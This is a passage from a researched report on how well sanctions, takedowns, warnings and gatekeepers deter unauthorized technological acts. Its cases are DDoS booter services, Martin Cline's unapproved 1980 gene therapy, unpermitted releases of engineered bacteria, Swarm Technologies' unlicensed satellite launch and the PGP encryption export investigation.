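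Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum, which give a rare view of what potential offenders believed. Some users asked which country was best for hosting illegal material, or advised routing attacks through one that would not cooperate with investigators. One knew that the United States had been unable to prosecute a man in the Philippines for spreading a worm. Others thought nobody ever got caught. The researchers chose the posts as illustrations, and most date from after the period they measured, but the posts do show people weighing the risk of punishment, often with bad information.

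### Sentences, takedowns and warnings

Since the 2010s, anyone has been able to buy denial-of-service attacks from websites called booters for around $20 a month. Customers include teenagers who want to knock an opponent off an online game or disrupt a school exam. Police in several countries have tried different responses to booters, so this is one of the few areas where researchers can compare police responses.

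Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019 using decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit. They modelled the expected number from the long-term trend and the season, since attacks rise in school holidays. They then looked for periods when the count fell well below that number and found that five matched events in the news.

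| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacker forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of Mirai, an attack program (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
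| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues doubt that the Mirai figure is strong support for sentencing, because other events were disrupting the market at the time and the effect ranged from a 47% fall in Poland to nothing detectable in France or Russia. They concluded that publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Harsher sentences did not produce larger falls either. The vDOS defendant, a 19-year-old, received a suspended term. Eight months earlier, another British teenager had been sent to a young offenders' institution for 24 months for running a booter, and the researchers found no significant fall. In a follow-up study, Collier and colleagues (2021) again found that arresting and sentencing key players had little lasting effect.

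Fear of arrest can even increase the harm from computer crime. In September 2016 Mirai's creator posted its source code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues think the creator feared arrest and hoped that making the code public would provide an innocent explanation for having it. Three weeks later an attack using Mirai caused outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix.

The longest of the five reductions followed a decision by a gatekeeper, a third party whose cooperation the offenders needed. The owner of HackForums closed its booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers lost the main place where they compared services. Some moved to a new forum, but it attracted only about 800 members. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested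 its operators.

The researchers started from the dips and then looked for causes, so some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, which is reluctant to extradite suspects. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146%, probably in retaliation.

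The cheapest response may have been the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets grew throughout 2017, levelled off during the campaign, and began to climb again in August. In the United States, growth sped up during the campaign. The comparison rests mainly on these two countries, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by undermining a shared belief that booting was harmless and practically legal. They distinguish this from classical deterrence, in which offenders recalculate their risks. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, since someone who thinks an act is legal also expects no penalty for it.

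### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the FBI's December 2018 operation using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back at a new address. Police responded with larger and more frequent operations. In December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working, and American and British police arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains.

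Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied both operations using four attack datasets and visitor records from the seized sites. Of the 48 booters hit in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the seized ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered in about six weeks. These figures may overstate the effect, because two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The May operation had no clear effect on attack numbers, and all 11 booters involved returned, typically within two days. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations.

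The National Crime Agency also tried to make people distrust all booter sites by setting up fake ones that registered customers and then warned them. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than five years earlier and far fewer claims that booting was legal. A few operators left the trade. One wrote that this source of income had become risky and unsustainable. The threat of punishment therefore deterred some people, but too few to keep the number of attacks down.

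### Rare acts and committed people

The people who gave up booting generally had little invested in it. Hardly any visitors to the seized sites used even a basic tool to hide their address, and many customers had wrongly believed the service was legal. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators, and they do not expect repeated takedowns to stop the rest. They would count it as a success if police reduced a mass market to a problem of skilled individuals, but unauthorized technological acts are usually the work of such individuals already.

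Warnings probably carry over least well. He Jiankui's team forged an ethics certificate and Morris disguised where his worm came from, so they already knew, without seeing a warning advertisement, that others would object. A warning could still help someone who does not know that an existing rule covers a new technique.

Action by gatekeepers should carry over better to rare acts because it does not depend on fear. A committed person will search harder for a substitute than a teenager who has lost access to PayPal, but a rare act may also require equipment or services that few suppliers offer. Six weeks with fewer attacks can spare thousands of people over Christmas, but delaying a single irreversible act by six weeks helps only if someone uses the time to prevent it.

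The treaty results are harder to apply to rare acts. Computer attackers can pick a victim in another country at almost no cost, whereas moving a laboratory or clinic is expensive, so displacement should be less common among rare acts. But someone planning one large act has more to gain from moving, and companies interested in editing embryos have already considered Honduras and the United Arab Emirates.

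## Martin Cline: lost grants and a lost post

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), took bone marrow cells from two patients abroad, treated the cells with new genes, and returned them to the patients. Both patients had thalassemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little working haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A UCLA committee had been considering a similar plan of his for more than a year and had not approved it. Cline was punished by his university and by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of American medical research, but he faced no criminal charge.

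### Two patients and a pending application

Cline and his colleagues submitted their plan to UCLA's human subjects committee, which reviews experiments on people, in May 1979. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for the federal bioethics commission, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel on 10 and 11 July 1980 and a 16-year-old girl in Naples on 15 and 16 July, and the UCLA committee rejected his plan the next day. The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), a federal ruling on his later appeal, also places the experiments before the refusal, which Cline learned of only after his return. He had therefore acted while his application was pending, but he had good reason to expect a refusal. Cline had been able to exclude direct competitors from reviewing the plan, and all four outside experts who reviewed it thought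 the experiment premature.

The committee wanted more work on mice first. In mice, the method had produced a little of the new protein for a short time. Even that required radiation to destroy the animals' own marrow and a drug to kill the cells that had not taken up the gene. The patients received limited radiation to the legs and no such drug, a version nobody had tested in animals. Both patients lived for more than a decade, helped by a different treatment of transfusions and a drug to remove excess iron.

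Cline also misled people about the DNA he was using. Federal safety guidelines covered recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together DNA from different sources. He had proposed to cut the spliced DNA into fragments before use so that the guidelines would not apply, but abroad he used it whole. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. The Israeli review committee, which had asked UCLA and NIH whether the guidelines applied, approved the experiment on the same understanding. Cline later explained that whole DNA was more likely to work and carried no extra risk. In Naples, he had only spoken approval from one division head.

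### What UCLA and NIH did

Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. John Fletcher, a bioethicist at NIH, telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. In September NIH wrote to UCLA's chancellor, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story. By 25 October UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of its division for blood diseases and cancer, as The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported. By May 1981 he had resigned the post. Cline remained a professor, whereas He Jiankui's university dismissed him.

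The NIH director appointed a committee of inquiry, which went back to UCLA and Cline three times for more information. Its final report, in May 1981, concluded that he had broken both the regulations on human subjects and the recombinant DNA guidelines. On its advice, NIH imposed these conditions:

- NIH had to approve each new experiment of his on people before it began.
- Both UCLA's biosafety committee and NIH had to approve any work of his that fell under the recombinant DNA guidelines.
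- Every part of NIH that funded him received the report, so that it could reconsider his grants.
- Reviewers of his future applications received it too, a requirement that lasted three years according to Cook-Deegan.

An advisory council at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a part of NIH, voted with one dissent to go further and end a grant that paid for gene transfer in mice. In January 1982 NIH told UCLA that it would withhold the remaining $162,283. Cline had applied for the grant about two weeks before he treated the first patient, and had written in the application that the design of any human therapy must wait for the mouse results.

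Accounts differ on how much funding Cline lost. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, a bioethics paper that compares him with He Jiankui, reports that he lost all his federal research funding. Cook-Deegan writes that he lost several grants. The Grant Appeals Board, which ruled in August 1982, recorded one withheld grant and conditions on all the others. The board was closest to the events, so the claim that he lost everything is wrong at least as of that date, though other grants may have ended later.

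### Why a funder could punish him

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, but none became law. NIH relied instead on the conditions attached to its funding. UCLA had assured the government in writing that its staff would seek committee approval for any experiment that put people at risk. That assurance covered staff wherever they worked, including Cline in Israel and Italy. He had paid for the experiments largely with non-federal money, but the rules still applied because they covered everyone at an institution that took federal funds.

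NIH also had far less to prove than a prosecutor would. It decided each year whether to continue a grant, and the test was whether more funding was in the government's best interest. On appeal, the Grant Appeals Board considered only whether NIH had followed a fair process and stayed within its discretion. It didn't matter that Cline had treated the patients before NIH awarded the grant. A funder can consider past conduct when deciding on future funding, so it avoids most of the difficulty that criminal courts have with retroactive punishment.

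Cline complained that UCLA's committee was slow, leaked his ideas and lacked expertise. The board accepted that this might explain why he went ahead but did not accept it as a justification. He also argued that his use of recombinant DNA had added no danger. The board replied that an assurance given afterwards did not address the worry that the next unreviewed experiment might be dangerous.

The same arrangement limited what NIH could do. The board called denying money for related research the "only recourse." A private clinic with no federal grants had made no promise to NIH and had no funding for it to withhold. For example, the government declined to fund work on in vitro fertilization, but private clinics continued it. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. Many private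 companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntarily, but NIH could not use funding to make them do so.

### The ten years before approved gene therapy

Cook-Deegan considered the punishment "swift and fair". UCLA did act within weeks of the news, but NIH took about 15 months to withhold the grant. He thought the main damage was to Cline's reputation and ability to do science, which was fitting if Cline had acted to enhance that reputation. More than 15 years later, nearly all molecular biologists would still have recognised his name. Nagin thought informal consequences of this kind could be worse than a formal sentence. The punishment was also new. When two researchers in San Francisco broke the recombinant DNA guidelines in 1977, apparently through a misunderstanding, the investigations ended without any penalty.

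No second case of unapproved gene therapy came to light in the United States before the first approved treatment in 1990. This is limited evidence that the sanctions against Cline deterred others, because such attempts were rare anyway. The one well-known predecessor was Stanfield Rogers, who gave two girls with a metabolic disease a virus that he believed carried the gene they lacked. According to *Gene Therapy Used in Cancer Treatment*, the virus was later found not to carry it. Cline said he knew of nobody in the country with precisely his combination of skills, so there may have been hardly anyone to deter.

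The methods were also poor, and remained so after approval became possible. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* describes little progress after 1990 and serious setbacks, including the death of an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, in 1999. A scientist who went ahead without approval in 1985 would probably have failed. But poor methods cannot be the whole explanation, since Cline had gone ahead despite them.

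A better lawful route probably mattered more. In 1980 no national body reviewed gene therapy as such, and UCLA's two committees each deferred to the other at first. In April 1983 NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee agreed to help NIH respond to a presidential commission's report on human genetic engineering. A plan published in January 1984 assigned the committee to review gene transfer into people, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts. Its members later wrote more than a hundred questions for applicants, so researchers knew what they had to show. National reviewers could also refuse a prominent scientist more easily than his own colleagues could.

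The new route was slow. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer surgeon at NIH, describes in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* how he sought approval to put a marker gene into patients' immune cells. In October 1988 the NIH director refused to act on a split vote and asked for unanimity. Rosenberg thought the demand strange but supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the study by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. Then Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, sued, and Rosenberg did not treat his first patient until 22 May 1989.

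W. French Anderson's case comes closest to meeting the test for deterrence. An NIH scientist who wanted to try gene therapy himself, he brought the rumours about Cline to Fletcher in 1980. When he treated a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency in 1990, he had approval. But he worked for the agency that had punished Cline, and would have had strong reasons to ask permission even without that example. Cline's case probably changed later conduct more by helping to bring about national review than by frightening scientists.

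### Bacteria on a roof

Two later breaches of American biotechnology rules took place outside medicine. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small company in Oakland, California, had removed a gene from bacteria that help frost form on leaves. It hoped farmers could spray the altered bacteria on crops to protect them. In November 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it permits for what would have been the first approved outdoor test (EPA, 1985). It then emerged that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its building.

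The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that the EPA proposed $20,000 in fines, which it later reduced, and suspended the permit until the company repeated the tree tests indoors. The EPA also accused the company of knowingly falsifying its application by omitting that one tree had developed a canker. The company admitted a "real lack of wisdom", according to Multinational Monitor's *Updates* (1986).

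The fine was trivial compared with the possible reward. Los Angeles Times' *EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State* reported that some in the industry estimated the experiments could lead to a market of $900 million a year. The delay hurt the company more than the fine did. It did not spray its strawberry plants until April 1987, although lawsuits and a county ban would have held it up even without the suspension. The company had also changed its conduct by then, spraying with approval while an EPA crew took air samples. The head of the industry's trade group said the lesson was "When in doubt, call EPA".

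Other companies applied for permits, but some looked for ways around the rules. In *Testing The Future*, Baskin (1987) found that some firms altered microbes with chemicals or radiation, methods cruder than gene splicing but largely unregulated. Advanced Genetic Sciences tested frost-fighting bacteria of this kind while it waited for approval. Mycogen killed its engineered microbes before spraying them, and its president said it chose this design because of the regulatory climate. The makers of two animal vaccines tested them abroad. Slow and uncertain approval, rather than the fine, seems to have caused this displacement.

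### Gary Strobel's elms

In June 1987, about 15 months after the EPA proposed that fine, Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, injected altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to protect them from Dutch elm disease. He had not asked the EPA or his university. Time's *The Renegade Researcher* reported that he knew he needed the EPA's permission. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gene Test on Alfalfa Plots Faces U.S. Probe*, Strobel said he learned of the rule only after starting and carried on because applying would have delayed him by a year. He also denied that the bacteria were genetically engineered, since he had made them by mating two strains, only one of which was engineered.

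The EPA reprimanded Strobel, told him to end the experiment, and required a co-sponsor for any future application. In early September he cut the trees down himself. Brock's *Campus Reacts to Strobel* reported that colleagues on campus criticised him harshly, but senior administrators welcomed the attention to federal rules. Strobel later recalled, in Distinctly Montana's *Montana People*, that the university stood by him but his grant money dried up. If so, the informal penalty was again greater than the official one. His career continued, and when he retired in 2005, the Montana University System's *ITEM 128-2001-R0905* praised his 42 years of work, including the research on elms.

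Neither Strobel nor the company seems to have had Cline's punishment in mind, and neither had much reason to. NIH had punished Cline, a medical researcher, by withholding medical grants, whereas the EPA regulated the bacteria as pesticides and mainly threatened fines and the loss of a permit. Strobel depended on grants, as Cline had, but his did not come from the EPA. The company's fine should have been a closer warning to Strobel, because it came from the same agency and concerned the same kind of organism, but it did not stop him. Cline and Strobel both complained that permission took too long.

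A funder could also penalise the whole institution. In 1986 the Department of Agriculture issued guidelines under which a university could lose all its funding from the department for a breach, according to Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*. The department had withdrawn them by December 1986, six months before Strobel injected the trees. Under such a rule, administrators would have had less reason to welcome the publicity he brought them and more reason to check what he was doing.

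## Swarm Technologies: a fine, supervision and a warning to the industry

In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, put four satellites, each the size of a deck of cards, into orbit on an Indian rocket. A month earlier the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites because they use radio, had dismissed its application. The satellites were less than 10 cm in one dimension, and the FCC doubted that the US military's tracking network could follow them reliably. Swarm had fitted radar reflectors, but only a small part of the network used the frequency they worked at. ARRL's *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer* quotes the FCC's warning that other operators might be unable to plan how to avoid a collision.

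Swarm did not tell the FCC about the launch. On 8 January, four days before the launch, the company applied to fly a different set of satellites. The FCC approved that application in February, unaware that the first four satellites were already in orbit. When officials found out, they set the new licence aside and opened an investigation, according to the law firm Pillsbury's newsletter, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019).

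### The consent decree

Swarm had applied for the licence it needed, so it could not plausibly claim ignorance of the rule. The FCC ended the case with a consent decree, a settlement in which the regulator closes its investigation and the company accepts a penalty and binding conditions. Under the FCC's *Order* (2018), released on 20 December, Swarm admitted acting unlawfully, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. The FCC noted that Swarm had admitted the launch "only after the Commission discovered it".

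The investigation also uncovered unauthorized tests. In 2017 Swarm had tested radio links between weather balloons and ground equipment, some of it in cars driving around Palo Alto. It had also tested its satellites and ground stations before the launch. The balloon tests suggest that Swarm was already careless about licences before the FCC turned it down.

For three years, Swarm also had to file reports before each launch (Fortune, 2018). Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch*, a post on a space blog, gives the timetable. Swarm had to report within five days of buying a place on a rocket, or 45 days before the flight. It had to report again when it shipped the satellites, when technicians loaded them, and around the launch date. These reports closed the gap that Swarm had used in January 2018, when nobody at the FCC knew that the satellites it had refused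 to authorize were on a rocket in India.

The FCC's enforcement staff had agreed a lower penalty with Swarm, but commissioners rejected it and the staff had to reopen negotiations, according to *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*. O'Rielly still thought the final amount was "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent. The FCC could have gone further by calling a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold any licence, but it declined to do so unless material new evidence appeared.

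### What Swarm paid and what it kept

The $900,000 penalty was only about 1% of Swarm's 2019 valuation and less than 0.2% of its reported sale price in 2021. Swarm raised $25 million in February 2019, according to Capacity Media's *SpaceX swarms into the internet of things with nano sat takeover*. CNBC (2021), citing the data firm PitchBook, put the company's value at that time at $85 million. In 2021 SpaceX bought Swarm, which by then had 120 satellites in orbit, and both founders became senior directors at SpaceX. The companies did not disclose the price, but The Information, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, gives it as $524 million, mostly in stock.

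The unauthorized launch helped Swarm get its main licence. On 21 December 2018, the day after the FCC announced the settlement, the company applied to operate 150 satellites of the size that the FCC had refused a year earlier. Swarm Technologies' *Application for Authority to Launch and Operate a Non-Voice, Non-Geostationary Lower Earth Orbit Satellite System* (2018) answered the earlier objection with measurements from LeoLabs, a commercial tracking company, which showed that its radars could follow the four unlicensed satellites. Swarm also cited the seven satellites on which its antennas had opened successfully in orbit, including the four unlicensed ones.

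The FCC granted the application in October 2019 and allowed Swarm to launch up to 600 such satellites, including replacements, over the licence's 15 years. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) does not mention the 2018 launch or the penalty, but it records that SpaceX, which later bought Swarm, had complained that Swarm understated the risk of collisions. The FCC could have refused to consider data from an unlawful launch, but it would then have ignored good evidence about safety.

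However, the penalty looks much heavier relative to the money Swarm had at the time. Howell's *SpaceX to scoop up Swarm Technologies for satellite internet project* cites a total of nearly $28 million raised before the sale. If that figure is complete, Swarm had raised only about $3 million before the 2019 round, and the penalty equalled almost a third of that. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm wants you to know where its rogue satellites are* reported that Swarm also missed a ride to orbit and withdrew two applications, with its second licence set aside. In March 2018, The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* described both the company's ability to get any future licence and its announced business with unnamed Fortune 500 companies as in doubt.

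The sale price is also a poor measure of what Swarm gained by breaking the rule. In Becker's terms, the gain should be measured against the best lawful alternative. Swarm could have flown larger satellites later, and by December 2018 it had three of standard size in orbit. The unauthorized launch therefore let it test some months earlier and gave it the tracking data. It also spared Swarm the cost of withdrawing from a launch at the last minute, which the Aerospace Corporation (2018), a research centre that advises the US government on space, identified as a reason a company might fly without approval. Outsiders cannot tell whether these benefits were worth more than the fine and the missed launch. But investors put in $25 million within about two months of the settlement, so the bad press that O'Rielly was counting on did not deter them, whereas Martin Cline's reputation never fully recovered.

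### Future licences as leverage

The FCC could have destroyed Swarm by refusing it further licences. A company that plans 150 satellites needs the agency's approval repeatedly. Moving abroad would not have helped much, because a foreign operator also needs the FCC's permission to serve American customers. The National Institutes of Health had similar power over Cline through its grants.

The FCC used this leverage only briefly. It set aside Swarm's second licence in March 2018, but by December Swarm had its three standard-size satellites in orbit, apparently with the FCC's permission. Swarm had launched without authorization even though it knew from the start that it would need many licences. It may have expected nobody to notice, or the FCC to forgive a promising company. The next start-up can see how the FCC treated Swarm, so it has better reason to expect forgiveness.

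The leverage probably did more to keep Swarm compliant afterwards. The FCC found no unauthorized satellite launches or operation by Swarm after the investigation began. That is consistent with specific deterrence, but the supervision would also have made a second attempt hard to hide, and from October 2019 Swarm had the licence it wanted. The leverage is much weaker against someone who needs only one launch, such as a university team with a single satellite, or anyone who can achieve everything in one act and never needs permission again.

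### The advisory and later cases

On 12 April 2018, before the settlement, the FCC published an advisory warning that breaches of its licensing rules "can and will result in enforcement action". The advisory neither named Swarm nor specified any penalty, according to *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* (Henry, 2018). Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space safety, told Henry that university teams were sometimes unaware that they needed a licence. The advisory could help those teams, much as Britain's advertisements may have helped would-be booter customers, but a company like Swarm already knew it needed a licence.

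Five days later the FCC (2018) proposed a simpler application process for small satellites, which it later adopted as an optional procedure. Satellite companies were threatened and promised an easier lawful route in the same week, so their later good behaviour cannot be attributed to the threat alone.

The FCC's 2024 presentation *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* lists three recent enforcement cases: Swarm, L3Harris and DISH. The FCC also reached a smaller settlement with R2 Space the same year.

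| Company | Settlement | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 2018 | Launched and operated four satellites after a refusal | $900,000 |
| L3Harris | 2019 | Sent 324 transmissions over 13 days on a frequency its licence did not cover | $100,000 |
| DISH | 2023 | Left an old satellite 122 km above the main geostationary orbit instead of the promised 300 km | $150,000 |
| R2 Space | 2024 | Transferred control of a satellite licence without approval | $8,000 |

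All three later companies had licences and broke the terms or the rules attached to them. So did Marlink, a satellite operator that settled with the FCC (2026) in January 2026 after letting foreign employees access American network equipment and customer data in breach of its security commitments. The public record shows no other American company launching satellites after the FCC had refused it permission.

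This is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks. Swarm's launch appears to have been the first of its kind by an American company, so the industry had gone decades without one before any such fine existed. But far more people now have the opportunity to do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) cites a count of 335 small satellites launched worldwide in 2017, up from about 120 the year before. With that many newcomers, some used to the habits of the software industry, a few imitators would not have been surprising.

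### Launch brokers as gatekeepers

The companies that put satellites on rockets may have done more to prevent imitators. Small satellites usually share a rocket, and a broker books the places. Swarm's broker, the Seattle company Spaceflight, put it in touch with the commercial arm of India's space agency to buy a place. After the launch became news, Spaceflight said that customers were responsible for their own licences and that it would never knowingly launch a satellite the FCC had refused, according to Quartz's *An unauthorized satellite launch in India threatens US regulatory reform in space*. Its president, Curt Blake, admitted that he had always assumed nobody would launch without approval.

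By July 2018 Spaceflight had a stricter rule. Blake told a conference that a missing licence would raise a warning about 30 days before launch, when technicians load a satellite into the device that releases it in orbit (GeekWire, 2018). Spaceflight would probably refuse to load the satellite then, and "without question" would not put it on the rocket. Other launch companies also promised extra checks (Foust, 2018). Peter Beck, the head of Rocket Lab, which was due to carry Swarm's next satellites, said his company would not fly anything without the required approvals.

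Spaceflight soon had to apply its rule. In December 2018 it arranged a SpaceX launch of 64 small satellites, and one customer could not show that it had the right licence. Spaceflight sealed that customer's satellite inside its dispenser, to stay there until it burned up in the atmosphere. The problem may only have been paperwork, but this was eight months after the FCC's advisory, when everyone in the industry had heard of Swarm, and only Spaceflight's check kept the satellite from being released.

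Spaceflight announced its rule five months before the settlement, so the fine cannot explain why brokers changed. Embarrassment was one reason. Another was the FCC's advisory, which warned launch companies that they might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from a rocket, which could disrupt the launch for every other customer on board. Checking early costs a broker almost nothing and avoids that risk. The check also stops a company that would accept a $900,000 fine to launch early, because the broker refuses to load its satellite.

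Brokers can still miss problems or deliberately ignore them. In January 2018, Spaceflight did not know about the refusal, and a foreign launch company may not care about an American regulator's decision. A company that owns its rockets needs no broker at all. The FCC also told launch companies to be careful with customers who start seeking another country's approval shortly before a launch. This form of displacement would leave the broker with a genuine licence from a more lenient regulator.

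The Aerospace Corporation recommended that launch companies require proof of approval before loading a satellite, and suggested that the United States consider requiring the same proof before a satellite leaves the country. It also wanted the FCC to give applicants an early review, so that companies would learn of serious problems well before launch. The Space Review proposed that launch companies make it easier to move to a later flight. A start-up that could rebook cheaply would have less to gain from flying without a licence, even if nobody checked for one.

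## Phil Zimmermann and PGP: a dropped prosecution and a relaxed rule

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries, although US law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. To distribute PGP, Zimmermann needed only two friends who knew how to post files online, whereas Swarm had needed a broker and a launch company, either of which could have refused. Officials investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the export restrictions.

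### What PGP did and how it left the country

Older methods of encryption require two people to share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Governments could afford couriers to deliver keys, but most people could not. PGP used public-key cryptography, a method invented in the 1970s. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a private key, which decrypts it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first sharing a secret key.

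The State Department listed encryption products as munitions because American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher quoted a senior official who argued that the spread of such products would help foreign targets keep information from the United States.

The controls applied to exports, but Zimmermann feared that Congress would restrict encryption at home too. A 1991 Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution favouring "trap doors" that would let the government read anyone's encrypted messages. Zimmermann said in a later court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he released PGP so that Americans would have cryptography before it became illegal.

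Zimmermann described the release in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). One friend, Allan Hoeltje, posted the program to Peacenet, a network that political activists around the world could reach. Another, Kelly Goen, posted it to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, a system of public discussion groups copied from computer to computer. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann believed the tag controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and did little to keep PGP in the country.

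### Three years as a target

Volunteers around the world helped improve the program, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992 in about ten languages. The US Customs Service took an interest soon afterwards, and by 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. A conviction would have meant 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. When he testified to Congress on export policy that October, he said his lawyer had advised him not to answer questions about the case (*Zimmermann testimony to House subcommittee*, 1993). In November 1994, customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour. By his account, they questioned him about the case and refused his repeated requests for a lawyer.

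On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney for northern California announced that his office would not prosecute anyone for the Usenet posting. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), which cites newspaper reports, he had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials. He declined to give a reason, so every explanation of the decision is conjecture, though documented facts support several of them.

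Prosecutors may have dropped the case for lack of proof. Zimmermann maintained that other people had put PGP on the internet. The Arms Export Control Act punishes only wilful violations, whereas the court in Robert Morris's case did not require proof that he meant to cause damage. The "US only" tag suggested that Zimmermann had tried to obey the law. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the investigation, because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent.

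The *News Release* (1996) by Dubois, Zimmermann's lead lawyer, suggested some legal reasons for dropping the case. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an "export", or that the export law was unconstitutional. The constitutional risk was real, because Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had been challenging the same rules in the federal court for northern California since 1995. Later in 1996, that court held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech.

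Public support for Zimmermann is also well documented, though its effect is not. People around the world gave to a defence fund, and several lawyers donated hundreds of hours. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, told AP (1996) that prosecutors wanted to avoid a "public relations nightmare".

Zimmermann's supporters also made the export rule look absurd. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a computer could scan, so a foreign reader could turn the pages into a working program. MIT Press had asked the State Department that January to confirm that the book was exempt, then wrote again to say it would publish if it heard nothing within ten days. It never got an answer. Officials had exempted printed code in other cases, but when a man named Karn asked to export a floppy disk containing essentially the same code as another book,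 they classed the disk as a defence article. A jury might have struggled to see why Zimmermann should go to prison over code that anyone could mail abroad in print, but nothing shows that prosecutors dropped the case for that reason.

The doubt about what counted as an export seems the likeliest of these explanations, because the government rewrote that definition within a year.

### From munition to ordinary export

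In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses. The White House memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) directed that posting encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could reach would count as exporting it, unless the poster took adequate precautions to keep it in the country. Anyone who repeated what Zimmermann's friends had done would now clearly need a licence. The new rule was looser for companies in some respects but stricter for people who gave software away.

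| Date | Posting source code online | Selling encryption abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Unclear whether it was an export | State Department licence, as for munitions |
| December 1996 | An export, unless the poster kept foreigners out | Commerce Department licence, case by case |
| January 2000 | Lawful for freely available code if the poster notified the department | Lawful at any strength to private buyers, usually after a technical review |

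Bernstein continued his lawsuit against the new rules. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department said he needed a licence for the source code, his academic paper and even instructions in English. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing). Officials had unlimited discretion, could escape their 90-day deadline by referring an application to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

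The opinion often cited as establishing that code is speech is not binding precedent. The court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. Bernstein had asked permission first and was still in court years later. Zimmermann had not asked permission for PGP, which by then had become the usual way to encrypt email. A programmer who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that it was better to publish before asking permission.

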